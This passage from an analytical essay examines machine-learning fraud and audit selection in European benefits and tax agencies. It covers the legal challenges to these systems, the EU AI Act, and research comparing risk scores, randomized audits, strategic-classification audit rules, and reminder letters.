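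Cnaf replaced its 2018 model in January 2026 and published the new model's code. The internal study covered both models, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), so the replacement does not end the dispute. The claimants expected a public hearing in spring 2026 and wanted the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Cnaf reports that it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. Better selection could explain the increase, but so could more fraud or more thorough investigations. Random checks would help separate these explanations and could also answer some of the legal objections. Cnaf's own advisers have raised the idea, and in notes from a November 2025 meeting of its ethics working group, Cnaf (2025) records that a debate about it would be hard to avoid.

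Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, uses machine learning to select child benefit recipients for checks. A legal analysis, *Udbetaling Danmark som digital forvaltning* (2024), found that these models discriminate by gender and that the public has very little access to the criteria. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) covers the agency's wider fraud detection system, which has up to 60 models. Amnesty warned that models designed to detect unusual living arrangements or ties to foreign countries could discriminate against minorities and migrants. It also argued that the system probably amounted to social scoring, which EU law bans. The agency rejected that assessment.

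Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, loans that support new claimants until their first payment. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that an internal fairness analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet analysed race, sex or religion. It considered it reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model, partly because an official makes the final decision on each request.

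The Swedish agency similarly argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage because a human investigator decides the outcome. Human review can protect people from a wrongful penalty, but the agency delayed payments during investigations, so even parents it eventually cleared could go without money they were owed (Lighthouse Reports, 2024).

### The SyRI judgment and the EU AI Act

In February 2020 the Hague District Court stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked personal data from different agencies to identify people at risk of committing fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* reports that the court found a violation of the right to private and family life. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections based on factors such as low socioeconomic status or an immigration background. The court did not prohibit fraud scores in general, and Rotterdam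 kept using its own fraud-scoring model until 2021.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates these systems more directly. Its ban on certain forms of social scoring has applied since February 2025. It classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. According to Computer Weekly, such systems must meet strict technical, transparency and governance rules, and authorities must assess the risks to human rights before using them. The Act limits exemptions for preparatory tasks, and a system on its high-risk list cannot use them if it profiles individuals. This could weaken an agency's argument that a score which only selects people for a check does not assess their eligibility.

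The Act treats tax and customs more leniently. Under its recitals, AI intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. A model that selects parents for benefit checks may therefore face much stricter rules than a similar model that selects business owners for tax audits, even if both make the same kinds of mistake.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefit decisions. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already use comply. It requires developers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but not to compare it with random selection.

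## Choosing audits for their effect on behaviour

An agency that wants people to report more accurately could choose audits for their effect on reporting, instead of aiming for a high hit rate and hoping that reporting improves as a result. Researchers have proposed or tested several ways to do this, most of which recover less money at first or involve audits that find nothing.

### Predicting who will report more

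A risk score predicts what an auditor would find in a return already filed, while a response score predicts how an audit would change that person's later returns. The two scores can rank people in opposite orders. Suppose an audit of a builder would find €8,000 of hidden income, but he would hide the same amount again the next year. An audit of a hairdresser would find only €2,000, but she would then report €2,000 more in each of the next five years. The builder has the higher risk score, but auditing the hairdresser would bring €12,000 of income into the tax system, compared with €8,000 from auditing him.

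Rabasco and Battiston (2023), in *Predicting the Deterrence Effect of Tax Audits*, tried to build a response score for self-employed people and sole proprietors in Lombardy, Lazio and Sicily. Their sample was 2,935 people who learned of an audit between October 2009 and September 2010. They used a random forest to predict, from each person's last return before the audit, whether the change in their declared income the next year would be above the median. The median was close to zero, so the model in effect separated people whose declared income would rise from those whose declared income would fall.

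The model marked 1,495 of the 2,935 audited people as likely to increase their declared income. This group's declared income rose by an average of €14,461, while the others' fell by an average of €15,431. Across all audited people, it fell by an average of €205.

These differences are surprisingly large for a model that predicted only slightly better than chance. On people left out of training, its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that were right with the share of actual increases it identified, was 0.60. Guessing would score about 0.50. Another method, AdaBoost, also scored 0.60, but the people it picked raised their declared income by only €6,460 more than the average for all audited people, compared with €14,666 more for those the random forest picked. Rabasco and Battiston do not state whether the €14,461 comes from predictions about people the model was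 trained on. If it does, the figure is probably far too high, because a random forest can largely memorise its training cases.

### Whether the audits caused the rise

Even a reliable forecast of who will declare more is not enough. The agency needs to know the difference an audit makes:

response = change with an audit − change without one.

The Italian model learned only from audited people, so it could estimate only the first term, not how much the audit itself changed what they declared. For example, a shop recovering from a bad year might declare €10,000 more even without an audit.

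To check for this, Rabasco and Battiston applied the model to 589,633 taxpayers, nearly all of them unaudited. Those it predicted would declare more did so by only €1,505 on average, which suggests that the audits caused most of the €14,461 increase. But the model was trained on the audited taxpayers and not on these, so if it had memorised its training data, there would be a gap between the two groups even if the audits had no effect.

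They also tested for mean reversion. People whose declared income fell in one year recovered about 18 percent of the loss in the next. Among the audited people the model picked, declared income had fallen by €2,873 the year before, so an ordinary recovery would explain only about €517 of their increase. This check is useful, but it applies an average recovery to people the model had picked because their income seemed likely to rise. Low gross income was one of the strongest predictors, and someone who declares €3,000 may be hiding income or having a bad year.

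The result can therefore be read as causal only if the agency had not disproportionately audited people whose income was about to rise anyway. Rabasco and Battiston accept that they cannot prove this. Their study shows how an agency might build a response score, but the €14,461 is not a reliable estimate of what the agency would gain.

Randomly assigned audits remove the need for that assumption. Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2021), in *Does perceived risk of future audits explain the behavioral effects*, used them to test whether machine learning could predict how strongly high-risk Norwegians would respond. They scored how well predicted differences between people matched actual ones, from 0 for predictions that contain no information to 1 for a full match. The predictions scored 0.85 for the adjustment made in the audit, but 0.002 for the change in deductions a year later (90 percent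 confidence interval −0.14 to 0.14).

The models could predict whose deductions an auditor would cut, but not who would claim less afterwards. People may still differ in ways the data do not capture, and the test covered only taxpayers with the highest risk scores. In Christiansen's simulation based on random Danish audits, however, targeting honest mistakes produced a large gain. An agency would need to audit some of its own taxpayers at random to find out whether a response score is worth using.

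### Keeping some audits random

The IRS has traditionally kept its random audits, which measure noncompliance, separate from the audits that collect money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) introduces Adaptive Bin Sampling, a method that does both jobs with the same audits.

A random forest first predicts the adjustment for every return. The agency can audit a few of the returns with the largest predicted adjustments outright. It converts the other predictions into selection scores and groups returns with similar scores. For each remaining audit, it draws a group at random, with higher-scoring groups more likely to be drawn, and then picks a return from that group at random. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours high scores, so the agency can move gradually from an almost random selection to an almost strict ranking.

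Suppose an office has 1,000 returns, staff for 20 audits and three groups. It reserves no audits for the top scores.

| Group | Returns | Average selection score | Expected audits | Chance of an audit | Returns each audit represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.25% | 400 |
| Middle | 150 | 0.3 | 6 | 4% | 25 |
| High | 50 | 0.6 | 12 | 24% | About 4 |

Because the office knows everyone's chance of selection, it can correct for having audited mostly high-risk people. If audits find on average €100 in the low-risk group, €500 in the middle group and €2,000 in the high-risk group, the 20 audits average €1,360. Weighting each audit by the number of returns it represents gives the true average for all 1,000 returns, €255.

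The drawback is that the estimate is unstable. Only two audits represent the 800 low-scoring returns, so each stands for 400. If one of them found €5,000, it would add €2 million to the estimated total, which should be €255,000. The method therefore lets the agency set a minimum chance of selection for each group.

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the results of random IRS audits from 2006 to 2014. They simulated 600 audits a year, chosen from more than 10,000 returns, and delayed the results by a year, as happens in practice. The table compares two versions of their method with purely random selection and with always choosing the returns with the highest predicted adjustments.

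| Selection | Tax found | No-change rate | Average error in estimated noncompliance | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, version 1 | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, version 2 | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

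Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection. It found slightly less than choosing only the highest predictions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Its estimates of noncompliance were right on average, though any single estimate could be well off. Choosing only the highest predictions gave estimates that varied less but were consistently wrong.

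Henderson and colleagues did not model deterrence, but they remark that it requires some randomness, because people who know that the agency will never audit them might stop complying. Their method can give every part of the population some chance of an audit, which would prevent the extreme case of Harcourt's argument, in which one group faces no audits. But in the example above, people in the low group have only a 0.25 percent chance of an audit, which would hardly deter anyone who knew it and cared only about money. The randomness may be more useful for detecting new evasion among people with low scores, as it was in some of the customs simulations.

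### Making honesty the best choice

A prediction model treats the return as fixed, although people may change what they report once they know how the agency selects returns to audit. Strategic classification, a branch of computer science, studies rules that account for this. Its results on audits come from mathematics and simulations, not from tests on real claimants.

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, consider an agency that gives a benefit to everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The score depends partly on records the agency already holds and partly on what people say about themselves. They prove that the agency minimises the greatest incentive anyone has to lie by not auditing people who would qualify whatever they said, and auditing everyone else above the threshold at the same rate. The exception is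 a report that cannot be true, which the agency should always audit.

Audit rates should be equal across kinds of claim because any lie that gets a person over the threshold earns the same benefit. If the agency audits one kind of claim less, liars will make that kind of claim. A model tuned for accuracy instead concentrates audits on the claims that were most often false in the past.

Suppose 1,000 people score above the threshold, 600 of whom would qualify on government records alone. With 100 audits, the agency can audit each of the other 400 with a 25 percent probability. In the simplest model of tax evasion, lying then brings no expected gain once the fine reaches three times the benefit. If the agency spread its audits over all 1,000 people, the fine would have to be nine times the benefit.

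*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends this to benefits of different sizes. It also assumes that, where several patterns of lying are possible, people settle on the one worst for the agency. Audit rates should then rise with the amount a false claim would gain. Suppose people may be entitled to €100, €200 or €300, and anyone caught lying pays twice the amount claimed. Someone entitled to €100 gains nothing by lying if the agency audits a quarter of €200 claims and a third of €300 claims. The agency need not audit €100 claims, because nobody gains by falsely claiming the smallest amount.

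A small change in the audit rate can have a large effect on behaviour. In one example, half of the people are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. If the audit rate is p, a person entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4p on average by lying and 1 by being honest, so lying is worthwhile only when the audit rate is below 25 percent. At 24 percent, everyone claims the higher payment and half of the audits find a lie. At 26 percent, nobody lies and the hit rate drops to zero.

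These results hold only if the agency announces its rule and keeps to it, but once everyone is honest the audits will find nothing and managers will be tempted to cut them. Penalties must also be heavy. With Britain's penalty of half the overpayment, the agency would have to audit 67 percent of doubtful claims. The results also assume that people know the rule and respond only to money, which many real taxpayers do not.

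In both models, audits always reveal the truth and never penalise an honest person. In the model by Das and colleagues, higher penalties can therefore only help the agency. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) drop the assumption of error-free audits in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*. In their main example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or inflate a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant who is caught instead of accepted loses 2. Cheating no longer costs less than earning the credential once the detection rate p reaches 20 percent, where 0.2 + 2p = 0.6. Checking more often deters nobody else but puts more honest applicants at risk of a false accusation.

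The applicant responds only to the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught, so rare checks with harsh penalties deter as well as frequent checks with mild ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a lender who does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and harsh penalties, while someone who counts that harm prefers frequent checks and mild penalties. An agency facing the same choice could save staff time by checking less and raising penalties, but this would harm the honest people it wrongly accuses.

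### Sending a letter instead

If many errors are honest mistakes, a letter may correct them more cheaply than an audit. The Norwegian tax administration tested this in 2018 on the roughly 15,000 people with the highest risk scores from its machine-learning model. It randomly assigned a third of them to a mail audit and a third to a letter, and treated the rest as usual. The letter asked people to check their deductions again and told them that six in ten taxpayers in their situation made mistakes. Recipients could still correct their filed returns.

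Auditors reduced the deductions of 65 percent of the audited group. About 11 percent of the letter group reduced their own deductions, which is roughly one in six of those who had probably made a mistake. The table shows the average effect per person, using figures from Kotsadam and colleagues.

| | Audit | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | NOK 1,625 | NOK 266 |
| Fall in deductions, same year | NOK 29,538 | NOK 3,584 |
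| Fall in deductions, next year | NOK 10,128 | NOK 3,900 |
| Extra tax over both years | NOK 9,123 | NOK 1,721 |

Kotsadam and colleagues conclude that an audit costs about five times as much as a letter and reduces deductions by about five times as much. In the table, the cost ratio is closer to six, so the letter brings in slightly more tax per krone spent. But ordinary checks would have caught some of the mistakes that people corrected themselves. Allowing for this reduces the letter's first-year effect to NOK 2,503 and makes the two methods almost equally cost-effective.

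Letters do much better than audits if only later behaviour counts, since each krone spent on letters reduced the next year's deductions by about 15 kroner, compared with 6 kroner for audits. The NOK 1,625 spent on one audit would buy six letters, which together would reduce the next year's deductions by about NOK 23,400. An agency with many high-risk taxpayers but money for only a few checks might therefore prefer letters. One that could afford to audit the whole group would collect more by auditing, because each audit still brings in far more than it costs.

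The letters might also work less well if people received them every year and learned that nothing happened when they ignored them. The trial cannot show whether this would happen. It also cannot show how long either effect lasts, because the administration audited the other two groups in 2019 after its lawyers insisted on equal treatment. Like the earlier Norwegian study, the trial counts dropping a valid deduction as an improvement.

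A phone survey about a year later asked 1,121 participants how likely they thought the administration was to check their taxes, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had received neither an audit nor a letter averaged 3.94. Audits raised the average by 0.22, which was only weakly significant, and letters had no detectable effect. Kotsadam and colleagues conclude that fear of another audit explains only a small part of the response, and that people had probably learned the rules.

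The survey may have missed fear that had faded since people filed their returns. But fear does not easily explain the letter's effect, and even people who did not correct their return after receiving it claimed about NOK 2,900 less the next year. For Norwegian wage earners, much of specific deterrence may therefore work through education. People whom the agency never contacts do not receive that education, so the trial gives little reason to expect general deterrence.

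### Comparing selection rules in the field

Introducing a model in randomly chosen regions first would show how it compares with the old selection method. To compare several rules in the same way, an agency could divide self-employed people into 300 groups, each covering one trade in one region, and randomly assign 100 groups to each of three rules. The first rule would audit the people with the highest risk scores, the second would use a weighted lottery like Adaptive Bin Sampling, and the third would use a response score trained on random audits. Every group would have the same audit rate. The main outcome would be the tax that everyone in the group reports over the following years, whether or not they were audited.

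The agency should calculate risk scores in all 300 groups, even where it does not use them for selection, so that it can compare low-scoring people under the first rule to similar people under the lottery. If Harcourt's concern is right, those who are almost never audited under the first rule should gradually report less. People with high scores should report more if accurate selection deters them. The total for each group would show which effect is larger.

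Suppose the self-employed people in a group report €50 million in tax, and accurate selection raises audit revenue from €2 million to €3 million. A 2 percent fall in reported tax would cancel that gain. If the growth rate of reported tax normally varies between groups with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2 percent difference between two rules. Including wage earners would make the loss much harder to detect, because if they brought the total reported tax to €500 million, the same €1 million would be only 0.2 percent of it.

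The choice of groups also matters, because a tax adviser with clients in several trades might notice that the agency treats them differently and tell all of them, which would make the comparison less reliable. Assigning rules to whole regions would reduce this problem, but there would be fewer groups and the estimates would be less precise. Assigning rules to whole trades would work better where advisers specialise by trade.

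The agency could also announce the rule in half of the groups under each method. If reports changed only in those groups, the effect would depend on people knowing about the rule. Every group would need some random audits to measure compliance directly. A welfare agency would also have to check whether people who stopped claiming were still entitled.
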